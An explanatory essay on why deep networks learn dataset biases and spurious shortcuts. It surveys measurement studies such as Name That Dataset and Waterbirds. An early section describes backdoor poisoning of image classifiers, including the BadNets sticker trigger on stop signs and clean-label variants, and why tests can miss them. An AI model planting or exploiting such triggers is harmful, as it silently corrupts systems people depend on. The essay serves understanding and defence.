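# Why deep networks learn the biases in their training data, and how attackers use this to plant Trojans

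## How a network learns from examples, and the claim in question

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the thing in it, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers give it examples with the right answers instead of writing rules for telling things apart, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its answers match. The network may match them by using the thing itself or something that happened to accompany it in the examples, such as the grass around cows or a metal token that one hospital leaves on its X-rays.

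Research on dataset bias studies systematic differences between a dataset and the part of the world it should represent, and the rules that networks learn from those differences. Research on Trojans, or backdoors, studies patterns that an attacker plants in the training data so that the finished network contains a hidden rule. Dataset bias and Trojans both seem to depend on the same property of training, but whether they do depends on how training works.

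### Training on examples

Take a network that reads road signs for a car. Its input is a photograph and its output is a list of probabilities, one for each kind of sign; the sign with the highest probability is the network's answer. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that there are only stop signs and speed-limit signs. The makers collect 500 photographs of each, and a person attaches the correct name, the label, to every one. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early paper on planted patterns, write the training problem in its usual form:

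$$\Theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} L(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i)$$

Here $F$ is the network, $\Theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers (mostly weights, often millions of them), $x_i$ is one of the $S$ training photographs and $z_i$ is its label. The loss $L$ grows as the network's prediction moves away from the label. Training searches for the values of $\Theta$ that make the total loss as small as possible.

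Nobody can calculate exactly which weights minimize the loss for a network of useful size, so engineers use gradient descent. They start from arbitrary weights and compute the loss on a batch of examples. They then use calculus to find, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. They move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeat the cycle many thousands of times.

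The gradient shows exactly what the loss rewards. The simplest classifier has one weight for each feature, which is any property of the input that a model can compute and use to predict. The classifier adds up the weights of the features present and converts the sum into a probability $p$ that the sign is a speed limit. The label $y$ is 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "stop". With cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, one photograph contributes $(p - y)x$ to the slope of the loss with respect to the weight of a feature $x$.

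Now suppose that 400 of the 500 speed-limit signs carry a yellow sticker and only 10 of the stop signs do. Before training, all weights are zero and $p$ is 0.5 for every photograph. Each stickered speed-limit sign contributes −0.5 to the slope for the sticker and each stickered stop sign contributes +0.5, for a total of −195. The feature "the plate is rectangular" is present in all the speed-limit signs and none of the stop signs, so its total is −250. Weights move against the slope, so both increase, the sticker's by 78% as much as the shape's. The formula uses only the size of the error and whether the feature was present, not whether the feature has anything to do with speed limits. A deep network also learns which features to compute, but the weights that compute them are adjusted using the slope of the same loss.

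Further training may not stop the network from relying on the sticker. The shape predicts perfectly in this example, but dirt and distance obscure it in real photographs, and then the best possible fit can itself rely on the wrong feature. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that can be solved by hand. A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$, with noise of variance 1. The predictor of $Y$ with the smallest squared error gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the weights are 0.09 for the cause and 0.91 for the consequence. More training cannot change these weights, because they already minimize the error that training reduces. If somebody then sets $X_2$ to a million by hand, the prediction jumps to about 900,000,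 while $Y$ does not change.

Training data sometimes contain evidence about which features are relevant. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) gives the example of cow pictures. If only 80% of them contain grass, the rest show that grass is not part of being a cow. Similarly, the 100 speed-limit signs without a sticker show that the sticker is unnecessary. But the loss is a sum over all examples, so these 100 only reduce the sticker's credit. Discarding every feature that has an exception would not work either, because a few mislabelled pictures would then rule out the cow's own features too. Arjovsky and colleagues instead compare separate collections of data. If grass appears with cows 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, the link is unstable and a careful method should drop it. Ordinary training pools the two collections and loses the comparison. The accurate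 claim is therefore that the loss does not mark which features are relevant, even when one could work this out from the data.

### Testing on more of the same

Engineers set aside a random part of the photographs as a test set and measure the network's accuracy on that, because the network might have memorised the examples it trained on. Since the split is random, the training set and test set come from the same distribution. If 80% of the speed-limit signs in the training set carry a sticker, about 80% of those in the test set do as well. A rule based only on the sticker would classify 890 of every 1,000 signs correctly.

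In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the shapes were moved, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by location. It could also have classified the training images by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. As long as the test images come from the same source as the training images, nobody can tell from the score which of these rules the network learned.

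The common practice of shuffling data makes the problem worse. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and that the makers of the popular MNIST version shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling made the two sets more alike, but it also removed the information about what stays constant from one writer to the next.

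### Four meanings of "bias"

In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) surveyed uses of the word "bias" and found definitions that overlap and sometimes contradict each other. The yellow stickers are a case of dataset bias, because the photographs contain a link between sticker and speed limit that roads in general do not. The paper's example is a collection in which every picture of a snowmobile also contains snow. A classifier trained on it may come to depend on the snow and then fail to recognize a snowmobile indoors.

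Inductive bias is a property of the learning method. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples perfectly, and most of them are useless on new data, so a method needs another basis for choosing among them. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) illustrates this with toy blocks. A learner sees a small blue cube that stays on the table and a small red sphere that rolls off. "Blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" fit these examples equally well, and only a prior preference for colour or shape decides between them. The choice affects the prediction for the next block, a small blue sphere, which is stable only under the colour rule.

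In the news, "bias" usually means social bias, the unfair treatment of people. It can come from the data, as when Amazon's hiring tool learned from past decisions to prefer men. But the arithmetic alone does not make a classifier unfair. A bank's classifier is meant to separate applicants. Society accepts rejecting people for very low income but condemns rejecting them for their ethnicity, even though, as Hellström and colleagues observe, the two are technically the same operation.

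Finally, statisticians call an estimator biased when its average result over many samples differs from the true value. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a guide from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes this systematic error from random error, which averages out, and adds that the statistical view does not cover all the risks of biased AI. Statistical bias is easy to confuse with inductive bias because the two interact. An appendix to *How to Shift Bias* shows that the strongest possible inductive bias gives the least variation between samples, and that it gives the smallest statistical bias if it is correct and the largest if it is wrong.

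A network that "learns the biases in its training data" learns from dataset bias, and its inductive bias helps determine which of the available patterns it learns. The sticker involves no unfair treatment and no statistical estimate, so the social and statistical senses of "bias" are not relevant here, except when a dataset bias concerns people.

### The sticker as accident and as sabotage

Suppose the photographs come from one town, where the roads department puts yellow inventory stickers on its newer speed-limit signs. Nobody assembling the dataset thinks about the stickers, and the network passes its test. In another town, a child sticks a yellow note on a stop sign. The sign's shape indicates a stop sign, but the note resembles the stickers on speed-limit signs, so the network may report a speed limit.

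Accidental patterns can be far harder to spot than a sticker. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an experiment by Dhar and Shamir on Yale Faces B, a standard collection for face recognition. They cut a 20 by 20 pixel square of blank background from the top left corner of each picture and trained a network only on these squares. It identified the right person about 87.8% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for guessing, so the squares must have contained some trace of how each picture was made. The experiment shows that a network can use such a trace when it has nothing else, but not that it relies on the trace when it can see the whole face.

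Gu and colleagues took a dataset of 8,612 images of American road signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They added copies of stop-sign images with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and labeled these copies "speed limit". Changing training data to change what a model does is called data poisoning. The network trained on the altered data classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on the original data. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

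Besides motive, the two stories differ in their labels. Every label in the town's photographs is true, and the sticker and shape nearly always agree, whereas the poisoned images have false labels and stickers that contradict the shape. A network can fit the poisoned images only by letting the sticker override everything else. But Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022), in *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, describe a version of the attack that keeps the labels true. The attacker adds a pattern to training images that already belong to the class the pattern is meant to trigger. A saboteur who put stickers on speed-limit signs this way could produce a dataset identical to the town's. Training uses only the photographs and labels, so it could not treat the two datasets differently.

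### The argument and its weak points

From here it is a short way to a general claim about security:

1. Networks learn any pattern that predicts the label in training.
2. Someone who can alter the training data can add such a pattern.
3. Tests on ordinary data do not reveal it.
4. So an attacker can plant a hidden behaviour.

Location in the stars and moons example counts against premise 1, because it is a predictive pattern that some networks reliably fail to learn. The network that learned it was fully connected, meaning that each unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut. "Any pattern" is therefore too strong. The premise should cover only patterns that the architecture can compute and that training actually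 picks up, which easily include a patch of yellow. The force of the premise depends on how wide that class of patterns is.

Premise 2 is about access. Wang and colleagues list three practices that expose people to attack: using datasets that others collected or labelled, renting other people's computers for training, and downloading finished models. Only the first limits the attacker to altering data. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training procedure, and in some of their experiments on handwritten digits they had to change training settings to reduce the error. Their results alone therefore do not establish the premise for an attacker who only contributes photographs. The premise would also fail in practice if an attack needed more poisoned examples than an outsider could get into the dataset. In the digit experiments, poisoning 10% of the training set was enough,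 but that is still a lot for one contributor to a large public collection.

Premise 3 holds for different reasons in the two stories. In the accident, the test set is full of stickers, which raise the score. In the *BadNets* sabotage, the test set contains no stickered stop signs, so nothing triggers the hidden rule. Testing on photographs from a second town without stickers would expose the accident, because the network could no longer use stickers to recognize speed-limit signs and its accuracy would drop. Erukude and colleagues mention this kind of comparison across datasets as a known way to detect bias. The *BadNets* network would pass the test in the second town too.

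Premise 3 would also be weaker if planting a Trojan always reduced ordinary accuracy, and there are signs of such a loss. In the digit experiments, the error on clean images rose as the share of poisoned images grew. In the road-sign network, average accuracy fell only slightly, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. A buyer who knew how accurate an honestly trained network was on each class might have noticed the five-point drop, though it would not have revealed that a sticker was the trigger. Buyers who have someone else train their network usually have no honestly trained version to compare it with.

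Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a network can give the sticker some weight and still classify a stickered stop sign correctly by its shape. A planted behaviour requires the sticker to override the shape nearly every time. The 90.3% reported by Gu and colleagues shows that this can happen when the training data include stickered stop signs labelled according to the sticker instead of the shape. The town's photographs contain only ten stickered stop signs, all labelled "stop", and these train the network to rely on the shape.

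## Dataset bias and how it is measured

The yellow stickers were easy to count for anyone who knew about them. They appear in 410 of the town's 1,000 photographs. For a million photographs from the web, nobody has a list of regularities to count. To measure how biased such a dataset is, researchers need a test that doesn't require them to guess what the bias looks like.

Dataset bias is a property of the data, so the town's photographs contain too many stickers whether or not anyone trains a network on them. Whether a particular network uses the stickers is a separate question. The two are easy to confuse because the usual tests for dataset bias rely on a trained classifier, and a poor classifier can miss a bias that is there.

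*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) lists several ways bias enters a dataset. Selection bias comes from how images are collected, since a keyword search returns only particular kinds of image. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits. They tend to put the object in the middle, and almost all the mugs in a Google image search at the time had their handles on the right. Label bias arises because categories are vague, so one person may write "grass" where another writes "lawn". *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) adds that one name can cover things that look quite different.

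Negative set bias is bias in the pictures that don't contain the object being learned. A classifier learns what a boat is partly from pictures without boats, and if none of them show water, it can recognize boats by the water as well as by the hull. When Torralba and Efros tested car detectors on pictures without cars from six datasets instead of one, the detectors' scores fell by 16 to 20% for three of the datasets.

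### Guessing where a picture came from

Nobody can measure these biases directly against the world, because the world would have to be represented by a collection of pictures, and Torralba and Efros point out that this collection could be biased too. So they compared datasets with one another, in a test they called "Name That Dataset". They drew 1,000 training images from each of 12 well-known collections and trained a classifier to name the collection an image came from. The classifier was a support vector machine, a simpler method than a deep network, and used hand-designed summaries of the images. It named the right collection for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

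If all 12 collections were fair samples of the same visual world, an image would contain no information about which collection it came from, so no classifier could beat guessing on new images. If a classifier does beat guessing, at least some of the collections are not fair samples. For example, suppose someone mixes the 1,000 photographs from the sticker town with 1,000 from a town without stickers. A rule that assigns every photograph with a sticker to the first town and the rest to the second is right for 410 photographs from the first town and all 1,000 from the second, or 70.5% overall, compared with 50% for guessing.

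We cannot tell from the score which town is unusual. If the second town used the same stickers in the same way, the score would fall to 50% even though the bias remained. So the test measures only how datasets differ and misses any bias they share, which may include the handles of the mugs.

The 12 collections had different purposes, which could explain why the classifier could tell them apart. Some covered cities and others the countryside, and some showed whole scenes and others single objects. To allow for this, Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from five of the collections. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection showed cars mostly from the side, another contained many racing cars, and in a third, small objects often hid part of the car.

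These differences made classifiers worse at finding cars in pictures from other collections. On the ImageNet collection's own test pictures, a car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 out of 100, while classifiers trained on the other five collections averaged 29.4. Torralba and Efros put part of the blame on the classifiers, since people grow up in narrow surroundings and still learn to recognise cars elsewhere. But they argue that if every "car" in a dataset is a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm could work out that a family sedan seen from the side is also a car.

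### The test on web-scale collections

Later datasets are much larger than those of 2011, with millions or billions of images from the web, and researchers hoped that their greater variety would reduce the bias. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test with three of them. YFCC has 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned images from across the internet, and DataComp has a billion from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. Liu and He trained a convolutional network on a million images from each dataset, and it correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

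The result held for other combinations of datasets and for an older network design. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of picking three datasets out of six, and the accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them and never below 62%. AlexNet, from 2012, reached 77.8% on the original three datasets. The most surprising case is ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to follow the exact procedure used to create ImageNet's validation set. A network could still tell which of the two sets an image came from 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

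To see what memorisation would look like, Liu and He made three fake datasets by drawing images at random from YFCC alone. With 1,000 images in each, the network learned every training label but scored only about 33% on new images. With 100,000 in each, training failed because there was no pattern to find and too much to memorise. With the real datasets, however, more training images raised the accuracy on new ones. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation, but these results don't show what kind of pattern the network learned.

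The pattern could be something trivial, such as the strength of the JPEG compression. Liu and He therefore degraded all the training and test images to disrupt such low-level traces. Accuracy was 78.1% with heavy blurring, 75.1% with strong noise, and 78.4% with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They concluded that the network relied on more than these traces. They also froze the trained network and fitted one new layer to recognise the thousand object classes of ImageNet. It reached 27.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights, so the network had learned something about objects while learning to identify which dataset an image came from.

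People find the task hard. Liu and He recruited 20 volunteers with a background in machine learning, let them browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, and asked each to classify 100 new ones. Their mean accuracy was 45.4%, and only two exceeded 50%. The volunteers mentioned some useful clues, such as the white backgrounds in DataComp, and some much less useful ones, such as the presence of people, who appear in all three datasets.

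### Traces of image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found the gap between people and networks suspicious. One of Liu and He's networks had only about 7,000 parameters but still reached 72.4% accuracy. It would be odd for such a small network to beat machine-learning researchers by 27 percentage points if the task required understanding what the pictures show.

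Their explanation is the original size of the images. Many DataComp images are only about 100 pixels across, while sizes around 640 pixels are more common in CC. Networks usually need inputs of one size, here 224 by 224 pixels, so engineers shrink large images and enlarge small ones. Liu and He had noted that their network could not directly use the original resolution after this step. But resizing computes new pixels from old ones, so the result still depends on the original size. An enlarged thumbnail, for example, is smoother than a shrunken photograph.

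Saleknia and Sabokrou describe an image as a pair $(S, N)$. $S$ is the content, meaning the objects, scenes and actions. $N$ is the nuisance, which covers resolution, compression and other traces of how someone made or processed the file. If $p_i(s,n)$ is the probability of a combination in dataset $i$, the best classifier picks the dataset for which $p_i(s,n)$ is largest. A measure of content bias should use only

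$$p_i^{S}(s) = \int p_i(s,n)\,dn$$

which averages over the nuisance. Two datasets could have identical content, so that $p_1^S = p_2^S$, and a classifier could still separate them perfectly if one consisted of thumbnails and the other of large photographs. Extra information never lowers the accuracy of the best classifier, so the best accuracy on whole images is an upper limit on what content alone could give.

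They ran three experiments on the same trio of datasets, with networks that scored between 84% and 87% on ordinary images:

- They generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels and gave them to the trained networks. Depending on the network, 746 to 831 of the textures came out as DataComp. Of 1,000 textures at 640 by 640 pixels, 493 to 571 came out as CC.
- They shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 by 224, to blur the differences in resizing. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.
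- They shrank each image, enlarged it back to its original size and subtracted one version from the other, which left only what resizing had changed. Networks trained on these residual images scored 88% to 89%, higher than on the images themselves.

The textures are the cleanest evidence because they have no content. They show that the networks had learned to use size, but not how much size matters when an image also has content. The other two experiments involve content as well. Shrinking an image to 112 pixels removes fine detail of every kind, and a residual image keeps the sharp edges of whatever the photograph shows. Liu and He had also shrunk their images further, to 64 pixels, and still got 78.4%, although with a hundred times as many training images. Resolution is clearly part of the signal, but these experiments do not establish how large a part.

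### How much of the signal is content

Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabelled images, to measure content without training on dataset names. DINOv2 was trained to give the same output for different crops and recoloured versions of a picture, which should make it less sensitive to resolution. They converted the images into DINOv2 features, compressed these to 20 numbers per image, and used a standard algorithm to group the images into three clusters. They then matched clusters to datasets in the way that gave the highest accuracy. This procedure assigned 46.95% of images from YFCC, CC and DataComp to the right dataset. For comparison, the same procedure with ten clusters assigned 81.8% of images to the right class on a standard set of pictures of ten kinds of object.

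They call this near chance, which overstates their case, since chance is 33.3%. A single layer trained on the same frozen features, with dataset names as labels, reached 66.91%. That figure may overstate how much the datasets differ in content, because the features also carry information about resolution. When Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with software that keeps the content and adds detail, a single trained layer could tell the enlarged images from the originals 76.6% of the time. Clustering got 50.01%, almost exactly what guessing would give.

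Clustering avoids the resolution trace, but it groups images by their largest differences, which may be between subjects such as dogs and beaches, so it can miss a smaller difference that runs through all subjects. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten clusters and larger versions of DINOv2, and the match with the datasets stayed weak. The exact score depended on the method, and fell to 40% without the compression to 20 numbers. They acknowledge that their approach depends entirely on the feature extractor, that it may miss concepts rare in its own training images, and that fields such as medical imaging may have no comparable network.

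In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed most of the information from each image and trained a new classifier on what remained. Their baseline is slightly lower than Liu and He's because their training runs were shorter.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0% |
| The image after compression and reconstruction by another network | 77.4% |
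| Outlines only | 71.0% |
| A map of which kind of thing is where | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| A one-sentence description | 63.8% |
| Boxes with the names of objects | 61.9% |
| The average colour of the whole image | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The result for the descriptions is the hardest to explain by resolution, because the classifier received only words. A captioning program may describe a blurred thumbnail more vaguely, so some information about resolution could leak into the text, but this would have to account for accuracy 30 points above chance. The average colour is an example of how hard it can be to separate content from nuisance. YFCC is darker than the other two datasets, and a classifier given only one flat colour per image beat the average human volunteer. The darkness might come from the scenes that people photograph or from how the files were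 processed, so it does not belong clearly to either $S$ or $N$.

The two groups largely agree on how the datasets differ in content. Zeng and colleagues found outdoor scenes and people in YFCC, and products and digital graphics on plain backgrounds in DataComp. Saleknia and Sabokrou found much the same themes among the images that their clustering had placed correctly, with more people and indoor scenes in CC. The evidence is consistent with the view that content reveals which of the three datasets an image came from in perhaps two cases out of three, and that traces of processing add to this when the classifier has access to the pixels.

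### The test on text

Text datasets offer a partial check on this dispute because text has no resolution. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) applied the test to six open datasets for training language models, including C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb. All six come from Common Crawl, and their makers cleaned them in similar ways. Neural networks could still identify which dataset a single passage came from significantly better than people could. Mansour and Heckel found that the datasets differ in formatting, vocabulary and subject matter, so the differences again include both traces of processing and content.

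Language models trained on these datasets also reproduced the differences in the text they wrote. A classifier trained only on the original datasets could accurately identify which dataset the text came from. Zeng and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a separate image generator on each of their three datasets. A classifier could identify which generator had made an image 77.6% of the time.

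The two sides of the dispute about images disagree about what the signal is, but the networks on both sides learned one, so the dispute matters less for explaining why networks learn the biases in their data. If the signal is mostly resolution, the evidence that networks learn these biases is stronger, because nobody put that trace there on purpose and the standard resizing step seemed to remove it. Saleknia and Sabokrou compare trying to remove such cues to playing Whac-a-Mole, because a network learns another cue when one is suppressed.

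In these tests the dataset's name is the label, so training directly rewards a network for finding the difference. Networks can also learn this difference without that reward. Liu and He took a network that had learned only to fill in missing parts of ImageNet pictures, froze it, and trained one layer on top to name the dataset. It reached 76.2% accuracy. The frozen network's features therefore already contained information about the dataset, although this does not show that the network relied on that information to fill in pictures.

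### Blank patches of background

A difference between datasets can mislead an object classifier only if it correlates with the object labels, as the stickers did with speed limits. The blank-background test, which Dhar and Shamir ran on the Yale face pictures, checks for such a correlation within a single dataset. If a network can predict the label from a patch that does not show the object, something other than the object is correlated with the label.

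Erukude and colleagues report that Model and Shamir applied the test to several standard collections of object pictures in 2015 and got above-chance accuracy on every one. The effect is stronger in collections made under controlled conditions. In COIL-20, which shows 20 objects on a turntable, patches of background gave about 28% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. In Imagenette, which has ten classes of web images from many sources, they gave about 17%, compared with 10% for guessing. When all pictures of an object come from one session, any trace of that session can help identify the object. Web images of one class rarely come from the same session.

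Medical images often come from a few machines under controlled conditions, which makes them vulnerable in the same way. When Dhar and Shamir ran the same test on Kvasir, a collection of images from endoscopic examinations, the network chose the right class 30.75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Part of a network's score on the full images could therefore come from how they were taken, and the score would then overstate how well the network recognises a patient's condition.

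The test only works on pictures with a part that is certainly irrelevant, and many have none. For those, Erukude and colleagues propose applying a wavelet transform to the whole image, which separates it into coarse and fine components, and training again. In their experiments, this lowered accuracy on web images, from 59% to 50% for Imagenette, but not on collections with known background bias. They suggest treating it as a warning sign of bias if accuracy does not drop. Some of the evidence for this rule is thin. Accuracy on the smaller Yale face collection rose from 70% to 80%, but the test set was 15% of only 165 pictures, so the rise amounts to two or three faces. A dataset may also be biased even if accuracy drops, since the transform can miss other kinds of bias.

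## Spurious features and shortcuts

The blank-background test finds features that predict the label, but a network that sees the whole picture may not rely on them, so the feature and the reliance need separate names. A feature is spurious because of how it relates to the label in the world, and a shortcut is a model's reliance on such a feature to make decisions.

### A causal definition

In the town's photographs, 400 of the 410 signs with stickers are speed-limit signs. Seeing a sticker therefore raises the probability of a speed limit from 50% to 97.6%. But if somebody put stickers on all 1,000 signs, only half of them would be speed-limit signs, as before. Causal inference has a notation for this difference: $do(S=s)$ means that someone sets the feature $S$ to the value $s$ by hand instead of merely observing it. A feature is spurious for the label $Y$ if

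$$P(Y \mid S=s) \neq P(Y) \quad\text{but}\quad P(Y \mid do(S=s)) = P(Y)$$

where the left-hand side describes the training data. A core feature fails the second condition. Replacing a stop plate with a speed-limit plate changes the correct label.

Correlation alone cannot distinguish spurious features from core ones. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of a bias as $P(a \mid y)/P(a)$, which compares how common a feature $a$ is within a class $y$ with how common it is overall. Stickers on speed-limit signs score 0.8/0.41, or 1.95, while the rectangular plate, which is a core feature, scores 1/0.5, or 2. The formula is therefore useful only after a person has decided which feature is spurious.

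In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts in software that identifies mobile apps from encrypted network traffic. They suspect a data field if it is strongly associated with the label, the protocol gives no causal reason for the association, and the association is fragile across datasets. Timestamps meet all three conditions. They can identify an app in one dataset but become useless where devices randomise them. A program can compute the associations, but only a person who knows the protocol can judge whether there is a causal reason for them.

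### Cows, praise and invisible patterns

Grass behind cows is spurious by this definition, because a cow on a beach is still a cow. A spurious correlation can still have a real cause and be useful. Cows are often pictured on grass because they eat it and farmers keep them where it grows. If a picture shows a brown blob at the far end of a field, the grass is good evidence that the blob is a cow, and a person would use it too. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task, since grass is the core feature for a network that maps pasture.

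Words are harder to classify because the same word can be spurious in one film review but not in another. Deleting "great" from "a great film" removes the praise, so there the word helps to make the label correct. Deleting it from "great, another two-hour sequel" leaves a complaint, so there it is spurious. I think the causal test is correct in both cases. A model that always counts "great" as praise is using a sound rule for most reviews but a shortcut for sarcastic ones.

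The third case concerns patterns that people can't see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network get it wrong, but so slightly that a person notices no change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many such alterations work by changing "non-robust" features, which are highly predictive but brittle. To test this, they altered images until a network gave a chosen wrong answer, then trained a new network on the altered images with that answer as the label. For example, a picture of a dog with an invisible alteration was labelled as a cat.

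The labels look wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary, unaltered images well, so the invisible patterns must also occur in real pictures of cats. In one version, the labels bore no relation to the visible content, so the network could learn only from the invisible patterns. In another, according to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), the visible features also predicted the new labels, but in a way that did not match the original classes. Networks still learned the invisible patterns.

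These patterns are spurious by the causal test, because adding one to a picture doesn't change what the picture shows. Yet they still predict the label in new photographs, and may do so wherever there are cats, unless someone deliberately breaks the link. A spurious feature can therefore come from a well-collected dataset. Ilyas and colleagues describe a mismatch between the human idea of robustness and the geometry of the data. On that view, the network has learned a real pattern that we would prefer it to ignore.

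Researchers disagree about whether non-robust features are real and how many adversarial examples they explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test: if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. The paper concludes that they fail this test. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* accepts that the features exist but argues that some adversarial examples instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Such blind spots are not features of the data, so they are neither spurious features nor shortcuts in the sense used here.

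### Encoded, used or overriding

"The network learned the bias" can mean three things, and a small model keeps them apart. Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Let $b$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let $g$ be +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and let the network answer "waterbird" when

$$w_b\,b + w_g\,g > 0$$

with both weights zero or positive. The background is *encoded* if one can read $g$ from the network's internal numbers, even when $w_g$ is zero. It is *used* if $w_g$ is above zero. It *overrides* the bird if $w_g$ is larger than $w_b$. With $w_b = 2$ and $w_g = 1$, a waterbird on land scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the answer is right but less certain. Swap the weights and the score is −1, which makes it a landbird.

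In a real network, a bird in clear view contributes more to the class scores than a bird half hidden by reeds. Even so, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that a bird classifier's class scores were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background.

Researchers test whether a network encodes a feature by freezing the network and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from its activations. The probe may find information that the rest of the network does not use. Researchers therefore test whether the output depends on the feature by changing it in the input, for example by replacing the background, and checking whether the prediction changes. They need to check the probabilities as well as the predicted class, since a small $w_g$ can shift the score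 without changing the decision.

Only examples where the spurious and relevant features conflict can show whether one overrides the other. Researchers divide the test set into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. This worst-group accuracy reveals failures that barely affect the average when conflicts are rare. If 95% of birds appeared on the expected background, a network that classified them by background alone would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

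### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset for this test. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Because they chose the backgrounds themselves, they knew that the background had no effect on the species, which is harder to establish for cows.

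ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, was fine-tuned until it fitted every training image. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. When training stopped after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give. A second dataset, of celebrity faces, showed the same pattern. The task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

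Low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a model has learned a shortcut, because some groups are harder for a given model. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023), accuracy differed between groups even when they were equally large and had no link to the label. Training on both groups together widened the gap compared with training on each separately.

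Kirichenko and colleagues provide a way to check this for the birds. They trained the same type of network on several versions of the data, then tested each network on ordinary test pictures and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training data | Worst group, ordinary test pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the birds on the expected background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
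| 95% on the expected background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All on the expected background | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The fall in accuracy from 91.9% to 38.4% tracks the correlation between bird and background, so the cause is not that the birds are too hard to recognise. Removing the background restores nearly all of the lost accuracy, so these networks used the background and often relied on it over the bird.

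In the last row, however, a network that had never seen a background during training did about as badly on ordinary pictures as the one trained with the 95% correlation. It can't have learned that water means waterbird, so unfamiliar scenery alone must have caused its errors. The right comparison for a suspected shortcut is therefore a network trained on balanced data, which many reports of low worst-group accuracy do not include.

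### Sentences that give away the answer

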